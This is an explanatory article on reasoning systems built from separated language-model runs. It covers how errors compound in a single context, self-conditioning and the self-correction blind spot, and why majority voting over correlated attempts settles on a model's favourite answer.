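# Reasoning systems built from separated parts, and the control of what passes between them

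## What it means to split a reasoner into separated parts

A reasoning system built from separated parts is an AI system in which several runs of a language model work on one question, and each run reads only some of what the others have written. A developer may run the same model ten times and take the most common answer, have a second run check the first, or have one run direct a dozen others. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes two commercial products that already work this way. Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of a model on the same task, and Claude Research gives different subtasks to different copies.

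One reason to split a reasoner into separated parts is that a language model continues from the text in its context, including its own mistakes. Separation prevents a part from building on earlier mistakes it cannot read, but it also keeps out useful evidence that other parts have found.

### Tokens, context and agents

A language model is a program that continues text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* for Claude developers gives the length of a token as about 3.5 characters of English. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. In symbols, the k-th token is drawn from the distribution p(t_k | t_1, …, t_{k−1}). A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token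 other than the most likely one. Anthropic cautions that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero.

The model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next output. It holds the user's question, any documents that came with it, and everything the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the limit for the company's current models as one million tokens, or roughly 3.5 million characters. This procedure never deletes a token, so if the model corrects a mistake further down, both the mistake and the correction stay in the context.

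Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, calls these steps a chain of thought and the systems that produce them reasoning systems. It compares models with and without a chain of thought on a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without one answers "sugar cube" at once, then explains that a white cube looks dark in coffee. The reasoning system lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them with the clues and settles on the coffee bean. In both cases the later text depends on the earlier text, so the first model's explanation had to fit the answer it had already given.

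The chain of thought occupies the same context as everything else, at least until the answer is complete. According to Anthropic, the software removes the chain of thought of earlier turns from the conversation on older Claude models, but keeps it by default on newer ones. So even a plain conversation with one model involves a decision about what the model may reread.

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that can act as well as write. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request, for example to search the web or run a program. The software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper about agents that share files and databases, notes that an agent's context therefore only grows, and a value the agent has read stays there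 as a fixed premise. If another agent later changes that value in the file, the first agent keeps reasoning from the old one.

### Who may read what

A sub-reasoner is one part of a reasoning system that produces its own output from what it is allowed to read. One formula covers all the designs in this field:

y_i = f(question, S_i, chance)

Here y_i is the output of sub-reasoner i, and f is the model and its standing instructions. S_i is the set of messages that sub-reasoner i may read, and chance is the random sampling of tokens. If the parts run on different models, f differs between them. An instruction that another part writes for i counts as a message and belongs in S_i. When S_i contains nothing written by sub-reasoner j, i is isolated from j.

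Gong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems*, give nearly the same description in the form of a graph. An arrow from one agent to another means that the second can read the first one's output. Each agent's answer depends on the question, which every agent sees, on its own subtask, and on the outputs it can read. (The definition in Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, adds a shared environment and a policy for combining outputs.) Intermediate results travel only along arrows, and an agent passes on its own answer without the material behind it, so a finding from two arrows away arrives in rewritten form, if at all.

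Gong and colleagues give the example of planning a trip abroad. One agent finds a flight with a stop in a third country. A second agent checks visa rules but never receives that detail, so it applies the rules for a direct flight, and the finished itinerary lacks a transit visa. The fault lies in S_i, since neither agent reasoned badly from the information it had.

A designer has to choose the topology, which is the pattern of who may read whose messages, along with any filtering, the timing, and the method of aggregation. A filter may reduce a message to a summary or to the answer without its working. Timing determines whether a sub-reasoner reads another's answer before or after producing its own. An aggregator, either a rule or a model, must combine several outputs into one. The familiar designs differ in how they make these choices.

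| Design | What S_i contains | Where the final answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain | For step t, all earlier steps: y_1, …, y_{t−1} | The last step |
| Independent attempts | Nothing | A vote, or a model that reads all the attempts |
| Generator with a verifier | For the verifier, the generator's output; for the generator, nothing at first and then the verifier's objections | The output that the verifier accepts |
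| Debate | In round one, nothing; in each later round, the answers from the round before | Usually a vote after the last round |
| Orchestrator with subagents | For a subagent, its assignment; for the orchestrator, the subagents' reports | The orchestrator |

A verifier judges an output that another part produced. In Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the verifier either accepts the output or returns it with feedback, and this repeats until the verifier accepts or the system reaches a set number of rounds. In debate, sub-reasoners read each other's answers and may revise their own. The formula still applies to debate, even though the exchanges look circular, if each round counts as a new set of sub-reasoners, because messages then travel only forward in time. An orchestrator divides a task, assigns the pieces to subagents and combines the results. Each subagent works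 in its own context and reports back.

*Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes the log of a small team of agents solving a school problem about the time needed to paint some remaining rooms. A "Math Solver" and a "Mathematical Analyst" read only the question. A "Programming Expert" also read the Analyst's output, and an "Inspector" read the outputs of both the Analyst and the Programming Expert. All four returned the correct answer, 49, and a final node collected their answers. Only two of the four agents had worked without seeing another agent's output. If the Analyst had made a mistake, it could have appeared in three of the four answers.

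### Two errors about the year 1900

There are 59 days from 1 February to 1 April 1900, 28 in February and 31 in March. February had 28 days because 1900 was not a leap year. Years divisible by four are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. A model that applies only the first half of this rule adds 29 and 31 and answers 60. Another run may apply the rule correctly but make a mistake in the addition and answer 58.

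Excel gives 60 when it subtracts the two dates because it treats 1900 as a leap year. Lotus 1-2-3 already did this to simplify its date handling, and Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that Excel adopted the assumption so that both programs could number dates the same way. Microsoft has kept it because a correction would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day. Lotus 1-2-3 would also have given 60, but the match would have been useless as a check because Excel had copied the assumption from Lotus.

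The false leap year is part of f in the formula. Every copy of the model has the same f, so every copy may make the same mistake, which is called a shared error. The addition mistake is an idiosyncratic error because it happens by chance in one copy and probably won't appear in the next.

Suppose five copies work in isolation and one of them slips. The answers are 59, 59, 59, 59 and 58, and a majority vote returns 59. If all five treat 1900 as a leap year, the vote is unanimous for 60. A verifier running on the same model would also miss this shared error. It can redo the sum 28 + 31 and reject 58, but it accepts 29 + 31 = 60 because the addition is correct and it shares the mistaken premise. To catch the error, the system needs something from outside f, such as a calendar or a model that learned the full leap-year rule. Not every outside source would help, since Excel also treats 1900 as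 a leap year and would confirm the answer of 60.

Real errors are seldom purely random or purely systematic. A model may have learned both the full rule and the shortcut, and chance may decide which it applies in a given run. If it applies the shortcut in three runs out of ten, a vote will usually correct the error, but if it does so in seven, a vote will usually do worse than a single run. Error correlation is the degree to which sub-reasoners are wrong on the same questions.

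Messages can also spread one copy's error to others. A copy that reads another's 58 and adopts it now has the same wrong answer, though nothing in f required it. An orchestrator can spread an error to a whole team by writing "February 1900 had 29 days" into every assignment, even if the subagents are isolated from one another. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement caused by messages from agreement with other causes. It compares the answers a group of agents gives after communicating with the answers the same agents give to the same question alone. Any dependence among the answers given alone cannot come from messages, but it may come from a common model, which can give its copies the same blind spots, or from similar instructions.

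Engineers knew about this problem long before language models. Designers of aircraft and spacecraft have installed several computers to do one job and let the majority override the odd one out. This protects against a random fault in one machine, but not against a flaw in the program that all of them run. When a shared flaw makes them all fail together, safety engineers call it a common-cause failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the related principle of defence-in-depth as using several layers of independent safeguards, and much of the protection depends on the layers being independent.

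Research on group decisions arrived at the same condition, that members judge independently. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if they do, and each is right more often than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts write down their forecasts separately, then read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise. This procedure chooses S_i, filters the answers through the summary, and withholds the summary until the experts have made their first forecasts.

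### Three aims of splitting

Developers split a reasoner for three different purposes, and a design that suits one may do little for another.

One purpose of splitting a reasoner is to interrupt a self-reinforcing loop, in which reading back an output makes similar outputs more likely. One such loop is self-conditioning, the rise in a model's error rate caused by seeing its own earlier errors in its context. The remedy is a fresh context, which contains none of the earlier conversation or reasoning except what someone deliberately puts into it. This requires neither a second model nor a vote. A fresh context keeps a stray 58 from influencing the next run, but it does not help with 60 if the model produces that answer unprompted every time.

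Another purpose of splitting a reasoner is to get several opinions. The sub-reasoners must then differ in their errors, whether through chance, different instructions or different models, and they must stay isolated at least until each has answered. If ten fresh contexts all return 60, the split has interrupted any loop there was, but it has in effect produced only one opinion.

The remaining purpose is to save space in the model's context. A model relates every token in its context to every other, so n tokens make about n² pairs, and Anthropic treats context as a finite resource with diminishing returns as it fills. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens in a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but the summary can pass on a wrong conclusion and omit the line that would have exposed it. For example, it might include "The interval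 is 60 days" but leave out the 29-day February on which that figure was based. Epoch AI adds that splitting the work saves time, and also computer memory, since a model that does five unrelated subtasks in sequence still carries the stored text of the first four when it reaches the fifth.

Splitting a reasoner to save space does not by itself interrupt a loop, because a loop can run through two contexts as easily as through one. Anthropic describes agents that have separate contexts but coordinate through a shared store of findings. One agent writes a finding, a second reads it and adds a follow-up, and the first reads the follow-up and responds. If the original finding was the 29-day February, the first agent can mistake the follow-up for independent support.

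## How a single line of reasoning builds on its own errors

During training, a language model mostly predicts the next token of text that people wrote. When it answers a question, it continues from text it produced itself, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the worry about it to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues. In 2023 Muru Zhang and colleagues described "snowballing" hallucinations. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) summarizes their finding as showing that once a model has stated something false, the text that follows often agrees with the falsehood. The model that defended "sugar cube" in the coffee-bean riddle did this on a small scale.

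A long answer can also fail without any loop. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of earlier steps. Its chance of getting n steps right in a row is p^n, or about 37% for p = 0.99 and n = 100. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this formula in 2023 to argue that models of this kind are doomed on long outputs. Arbuzov and colleagues object that errors are neither equally likely nor independent. They argue that only about one token in ten depends on distant context, and that a mistake at one of these tokens sets the direction of what follows, so errors cluster. Their paper reviews existing results and reports no new measurements, but their objection shows that an experiment has to test whether an error raises the error rate of later steps, as in a self-reinforcing loop, or leaves it unchanged, as in ordinary compounding.

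### The running-sum experiment

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task simple enough that only its length could make it hard. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with an integer between −99 and 99. Each turn gave the model a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total, without writing out any reasoning. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total goes from 0 to 88 and then to 57. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt.

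They ran the task on two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The model made almost no mistakes when it only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the difficulty came from keeping track of the running total.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn on its own. A turn counted as correct if the new total equalled the model's own previous total plus the right number, even if the previous total was wrong, so a single slip made only one turn count as incorrect. The models' accuracy fell over the turns by this measure too, whereas it would have stayed level if their error rate were constant.

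Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, and only length could explain that. Raising the fraction of wrong answers lowered accuracy further without lengthening the history, an effect called self-conditioning.

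Larger models stayed accurate over many more turns. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The paper is inconsistent about how size affects this self-conditioning. According to its text, size does not reduce the effect, while according to a figure caption, size increases it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals is also a set of examples, and larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern they find.

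To see whether this matters outside an artificial task, they read through failed runs of agents on three benchmarks. Agents kept repeating or building on their own mistakes in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions that need tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These figures are judgements from reading logs. Without planted errors, nobody can tell whether an agent repeats a failed action because of self-conditioning or because it has no better idea.

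### Attempts to interrupt the loop

Sinha and colleagues told the model at each turn to re-examine its last total and recalculate if necessary, but this did not eliminate the effect. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps did better in the early turns, but the checking filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

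Voting helped only a little. At each turn, Gemma3 12B generated several answers, enough to match the number of tokens in a written chain of thought, and the most common one was kept. A likely reason it didn't help more is that the samples, though generated separately, all read the same history, including the earlier errors.

A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in context, worked better. The fewer turns it kept, the longer Gemma3 12B stayed accurate. The task suits this method unusually well because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. A short window both shortens the context and removes earlier errors, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from keeping the model from building on its own errors.

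Thinking had the largest effect. When Qwen3 models produced a chain of thought before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step was not enough, since Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when Sinha and colleagues gave them a history with worked steps. They offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a thinking model for right answers, which may weaken its tendency to continue the pattern in its context. Or the software may have protected the model by deleting the thinking from earlier turns and leaving only the totals. If deletion is what protects the model, the newer Claude models, which keep earlier thinking by default, would not benefit from it.

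### What clearing the context saves

An example with invented rates shows how much a loop of this kind can cost. Suppose a model makes an error on 2% of steps while its history is clean, and on 10% of steps once the history contains an error. The chance that the history is still clean at step t is 0.98^(t−1). The expected number of errors over 100 steps is therefore the sum, for t from 1 to 100, of

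0.02 × 0.98^(t−1) + 0.10 × (1 − 0.98^(t−1)),

which comes to 10 − 4 × (1 − 0.98^100), or about 6.5. If the software clears the context every ten steps, each block of ten starts again at the 2% rate and produces 1 − 4 × (1 − 0.98^10), or about 0.27 errors.

| Invented case, 100 steps | Expected errors | Chance of no error at all |
|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout, no loop | 2.0 | 13% |
| 2%, then 10% after the first error | 6.5 | 13% |
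| The same, with the context cleared every ten steps | 2.7 | 13% |

The last column is the same in all three rows because the loop starts only after the first error. In this example, clearing the context would help with a hundred separate records, where each avoided mistake is a gain, but not with a proof or a calculation that one mistake ruins. Only a lower basic error rate would help there. Sinha and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a model with accuracy p per step completes ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. At 98% accuracy per step, half of all runs last about 34 steps, and at 99% about 69.

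The example assumes that whatever the software carries from one context into the next is correct. In the running-sum task, the software would carry the total. If the total is already wrong when the software clears the context, the next block starts from the wrong number, and the turns that could have exposed the mistake are gone.

Serval examined this kind of carried value in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (October 2026). Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, read 400 records one at a time. For each record, it wrote a running count and the sum of two numbers, or a flag if the record's code had appeared before. The model made no mistakes in the count in 8,000 steps on each of two machines. Serval then changed the count in one of the model's earlier lines to a value ten too high. Twenty steps later, the count was still ten too high in all 20 runs. When each new message began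 with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, the model in these runs made one error and then counted correctly from the wrong value, and its error rate did not rise. A wrong value can therefore persist without self-conditioning, and a fresh context removes it only if the correct value comes from somewhere else.

Serval also found that error-free text can disrupt the count. A block of irrelevant prose and codes before each record made the count fail in 20 of 20 runs on both machines. In a later test over 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant block alone, in 19 with the block and neutral filler, and in none with the block and an exact reminder of the count. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the true count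 and four returned to it but lost it again. The reminders came from a program that knew the right answer, which a working system usually lacks, and the experiment covers only one small model and a trivial count. But it suggests that a summary placed in a fresh context needs to state the current position exactly, and perhaps repeatedly.

### Errors a model corrects only in other people's text

Self-conditioning makes new errors more likely. Models also often fail to correct earlier errors in their own output, even when they would correct the same errors in someone else's. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot. In one test, he asks a model what 1 + 1 is. The model corrects the wrong answer 3 to 2 when it appears in the user's message, but leaves it uncorrected and stops when the software puts it at the start of the model's own reply.

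Tsui ran such pairs on 14 open models that either are not reasoning models, such as Llama 3.1 from 2024, or ran with thinking switched off, such as Qwen3 from 2025. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty solutions of competition mathematics. He defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the same error from the user),

and it averaged 64.5%. This does not mean that models missed 64.5% of their errors. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, and 28.4% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 64.5%. Two closed models had smaller ones, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

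Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. For Qwen3-32B with thinking switched off, it raised the share of right answers after the model's own errors from 4.5% to 79.3%. So the models already had the ability to find the mistakes, and the added word triggered it.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. The typical answer in the usual training datasets contains no "wait", "but" or "however", because people prefer polished answers and those who assemble the data select for them. Datasets for training reasoning models contain dozens of such words per example. A model trained on many texts in which "Wait" comes before a recheck will tend to recheck after it. Tsui tested this explanation by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples containing corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. He also found a pattern in the internal activity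 of two small models that tracks whether a passage belongs to the user or to the model. Shifting the activity towards "user" made the models correct themselves more. The word "Wait" hardly changed this pattern, so it must work differently.

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) attempt a mathematical account of the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and multiply together the matrices that describe how each step passes a disturbance on to the next. The spectral radius ρ of the product, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether disturbances eventually grow or die out. They state that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" overcomes it when the word's relative strength exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The account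 fails on its own terms, because the proof of the second statement arrives at the opposite inequality, and because the threshold is zero or negative when ρ is at least 1, so any word with any effect would overcome the blind spot. The theory also treats only the model's own error as an internal disturbance and the user's error as ordinary text, whereas Tsui supplied both as text.

A further experiment suggests that the blind spot lies more in naming an error than in finding it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's thinking and asked the model to check its reasoning. They then repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or an entry in a memory store. Models explicitly rejected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was repeated this way. The increase was statistically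 significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, each tested on 30 problems. In a control on one model, repeating the claim inside the thinking barely helped. Final answers did not change significantly in the main experiment, because models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the false claim.

The same paper separately tested Qwen2.5-72B on problems it had previously solved. A false claim planted in the model's own thinking ended up in its final answer about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the same claim came from an outside source.

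These results are a reason to show finished work to a checker as someone else's text, but the gain on real mistakes may be modest. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When he presented these as a user's errors, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. He cannot tell whether the models lacked the knowledge to see the remaining errors or had it and did not use it.

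### The loop in current reasoning models

Reasoning models avoid much of this. Tsui found little or no blind spot in them, and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on reached the right answer 89.4% of the time after errors were planted as if they were its own. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false claim every time, even inside its own thinking. Thinking also lets models carry a calculation further. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that GPT-5, asked for a single sum over many dictionary words, managed more than 2,100 additions in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, while large models without a chain of thought managed no more than six.

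*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents another long calculation, a chain of 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier results, as evidence against the pessimism of Sinha and colleagues. To complete such a chain half the time, a model must make an error on fewer than about 0.4% of steps, so success is evidence of a low basic error rate. But a run that stays correct never starts the loop, so it provides little evidence about what would happen after a mistake.

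Worked solutions in the context are harder to resist than bare wrong totals. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with a wrong solution to it, and told them to verify the solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one wrong draft had these effects:

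| Model | Accuracy without a draft | With one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost far less accuracy than the open models, and on some of the other competitions they lost none. Telling most of the other models in the prompt that the draft was wrong did not restore their lost accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also compared the structure of solutions to a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The models' attempts resembled the wrong draft more when they had been shown it than when they had not.

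Qwen3 models thus ignored wrong totals in one experiment and followed wrong solutions in another, probably because a wrong solution to the same problem gives the model a complete method to copy, which a bare total from an earlier turn does not. Most of the drafts also came from other models, so the drop measures the influence of wrong text in general rather than of a model's own errors. In one test, though, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer, and its accuracy declined from round to round. A majority vote over its independent attempts improved steadily as the number of attempts grew.

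Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh whenever it judged a draft wrong. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had reached with no draft. The trained model also made worse use of correct drafts.

Earlier errors and length both still contribute to later mistakes in long answers. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, used tasks in which every element of a long answer has one correct value, such as the entries in a product of two matrices. Their study covers more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and MiniMax M2.5. They altered elements of an answer partway through to separate the effect of earlier errors from that of length. Earlier errors made further errors more likely, and the correctness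 of the whole answer so far had more influence than the correctness of the elements just before. Length also increased errors independently, but only up to a limit.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) places more emphasis on context length. Its working hypothesis is that a model's own earlier output lowers accuracy even when it is irrelevant to the current problem. It proposes compressing the context and training the model to behave as it does when the context is short.

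GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models that Cheng and colleagues tested with wrong drafts, date from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. The results suggest that the loop was weaker in the best reasoning models of that year, though these models still lost a few points on some competitions when shown a wrong solution. They provide less evidence about mistakes inside one long chain of thought, which the model keeps rereading until it answers. The evidence on fresh contexts addresses whether such a chain can reinforce a wrong answer when the model checks its work.

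A model's earlier steps can help it as well as harm it. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) had models carry out a known solution to a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. When GPT-5.2 got the first of eight consecutive moves right, it usually got the following ones right too. The study did not insert right or wrong first moves itself, so some of this may reflect easy stretches of the puzzle. But on longer versions, GPT-5.2 did better when it made several moves in each context than when it started a fresh context for every move. With a fresh context for every move, a model saw only the current position. If it made a wrong move, every later call started from the wrong position and had no earlier moves that could reveal the mistake.

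## Independent attempts combined by a vote

When every attempt starts from the question and nothing passes between attempts, a wrong state in one context cannot carry over to another. The simplest such system samples N answers and returns the most common one.

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced this method, called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Models usually wrote a single chain of thought, always taking the most likely next token. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains per question and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. This raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They expected the method to work because different correct chains end at the same answer, while faulty chains are less likely to agree. Cheng and colleagues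 used this kind of vote in their test, where it kept improving while repeated revision got worse.

### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's theorem of 1785 shows how much a vote can gain. Suppose five voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

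If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, and with 101 such voters the figure is about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to 32% with five voters and about 2% with 101.

### Why a vote settles on the model's favourite answer

When all the votes come from one model, each run has the same chance of giving a particular answer to a given question. In the example of the year 1900, suppose the model gives the wrong answer, 60, with probability 0.7 and the right answer, 59, with probability 0.3.

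| Runs | Chance that the vote returns 59 | Chance that at least one run returns 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 83% |
| 25 | 2% | over 99.9% |

If a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, the chance that the vote is right goes to zero as the number of runs grows. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) contains a short proof, based on the fact that each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. A user who saw 17 of 25 runs agree on 60 would learn that the model tends to answer 60, but not whether 60 is correct.

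The last column of the table shows coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) noted that coverage keeps rising with more samples after the vote has levelled off. It also estimates that a vote needs at most about 4/(p₁ − p₂)² samples to identify the more common of two leading answers with 95% confidence, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of those answers. That is 25 samples for a gap of 40 percentage points and 400 for a gap of 10, so a few dozen samples are enough on most questions.

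Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit of voting the modal ceiling. As the number of attempts grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Accuracy can fall along the way, because a small vote sometimes gets a hard question right by luck, which becomes less likely with more attempts.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested this prediction on 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. They estimated how often each model gave each answer to each question, then used those estimates to calculate how accurate votes of different sizes should be. Over 650 combinations of model, benchmark and team size, the calculation was off by 0.48 percentage points on average. Going from 2 voters to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, although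 coverage on GSM8K rose from 34% for one attempt to 54% for thirty.

These gains are far smaller than those of Wang and colleagues, probably because the prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning. A model that answers without reasoning first mostly repeats the same answer. Two of the 13 models reasoned first regardless of the prompt, and voting over thirty attempts raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Raising the temperature did not make up for the lack of reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the coverage of thirty attempts from 33% to 47%, but the accuracy of the vote stayed at about 30% because the added variety was mostly other wrong answers.

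### The effective number of votes

People in one household tend to resemble each other, so a survey of eight members of one household yields less information than a survey of eight strangers. Statisticians correct for this with a formula that Bay and Yearick apply to repeated attempts. Let Y_i be 1 if attempt i is right and 0 if it is wrong, let s be the chance that an attempt is right, and let ρ be the correlation between any two attempts. Each Y_i has variance s(1 − s), and each pair has covariance ρs(1 − s). A sum of N attempts contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so

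Var(Y_1 + … + Y_N) = N s(1 − s) [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the fraction of right answers, s(1 − s)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. With M independent attempts it would be s(1 − s)/M. The two are equal when M is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which is the effective number of votes. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3. They count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. A hundred attempts would count as 3.26, and no number of attempts can exceed 1/ρ, here 3.33.

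Isolated runs of one model are correlated across questions, because a right answer in one run suggests that the question is easy for this model and that the other runs are right too. On any single question, the runs are independent given the model's chance of answering it correctly. The correlation ρ is the variance of the model's success rate from question to question, divided by s(1 − s), where s is its average success rate. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured values between 0.53 and 0.97, so thirty attempts by any one of their models were equivalent to fewer than two uncorrelated attempts.

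N_eff describes how precisely the attempts measure a model's average accuracy, not how accurate their vote is. Suppose a model faces two-answer questions and is right in 90% of runs on six questions out of ten, and in 15% of runs on the other four. Its average accuracy is 60%, ρ is 0.56, and N_eff approaches 1.8. A large vote gets only the first six questions right, so it scores 60%, the same as a single run. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that a large vote can change accuracy on two-answer questions by at most 2s(1 − s)(1 − ρ). At an accuracy of 60% and a correlation of 0.8, the limit is just under 10 percentage points.

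### The error that remains with many models

Voters from different models can have different favourite answers, so mixing models might raise the ceiling. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how much error remains if the models' mistakes are correlated. In their mathematical model, each language model j has a hidden score on a true-or-false question,

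Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j.

Here U describes how easy the question is for all the models and ξ_j is the separate luck of model j. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold, chosen so that it errs on a fraction ε of questions. With more and more models, the separate luck averages out, and the majority is wrong whenever U is so low that more than half of the models err. This happens with probability

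Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model errs on 20% of questions and ρ is 0.55, endlessly many models still err on about 13%. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no rule for combining the answers can do better under these assumptions, which include equal accuracy and equal correlation for all models. Their ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, so it does not belong in the formula for N_eff.

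The value 0.55 is the average among 12 real models on medical exam questions converted to yes-or-no form. The five most accurate models together erred on 17.0% of the questions, and five models chosen for the new information each added erred on 16.3%. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, erred on 16.9% in one of the runs, so the second group improved on it by less than a percentage point.

### Different prompts for the same model

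Giving each attempt a different method takes fewer computing resources than running several models. Nitarach tried this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3), a competition with 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. His system had five hours on one graphics processor. It ran eight attempts per problem with the open model gpt-oss-120b, let each attempt run Python code, and gave confident attempts more weight in the vote. When all eight attempts used the same prompt, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs.

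He then prompted some of the attempts to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and recall standard techniques. Three mixtures of these prompts with the original scored 40, 40 and 38. When all eight attempts used one of the alternatives, the scores ranged from 36 to 39. A prompt to write code first scored 41, but two repeats scored 38 and 34.

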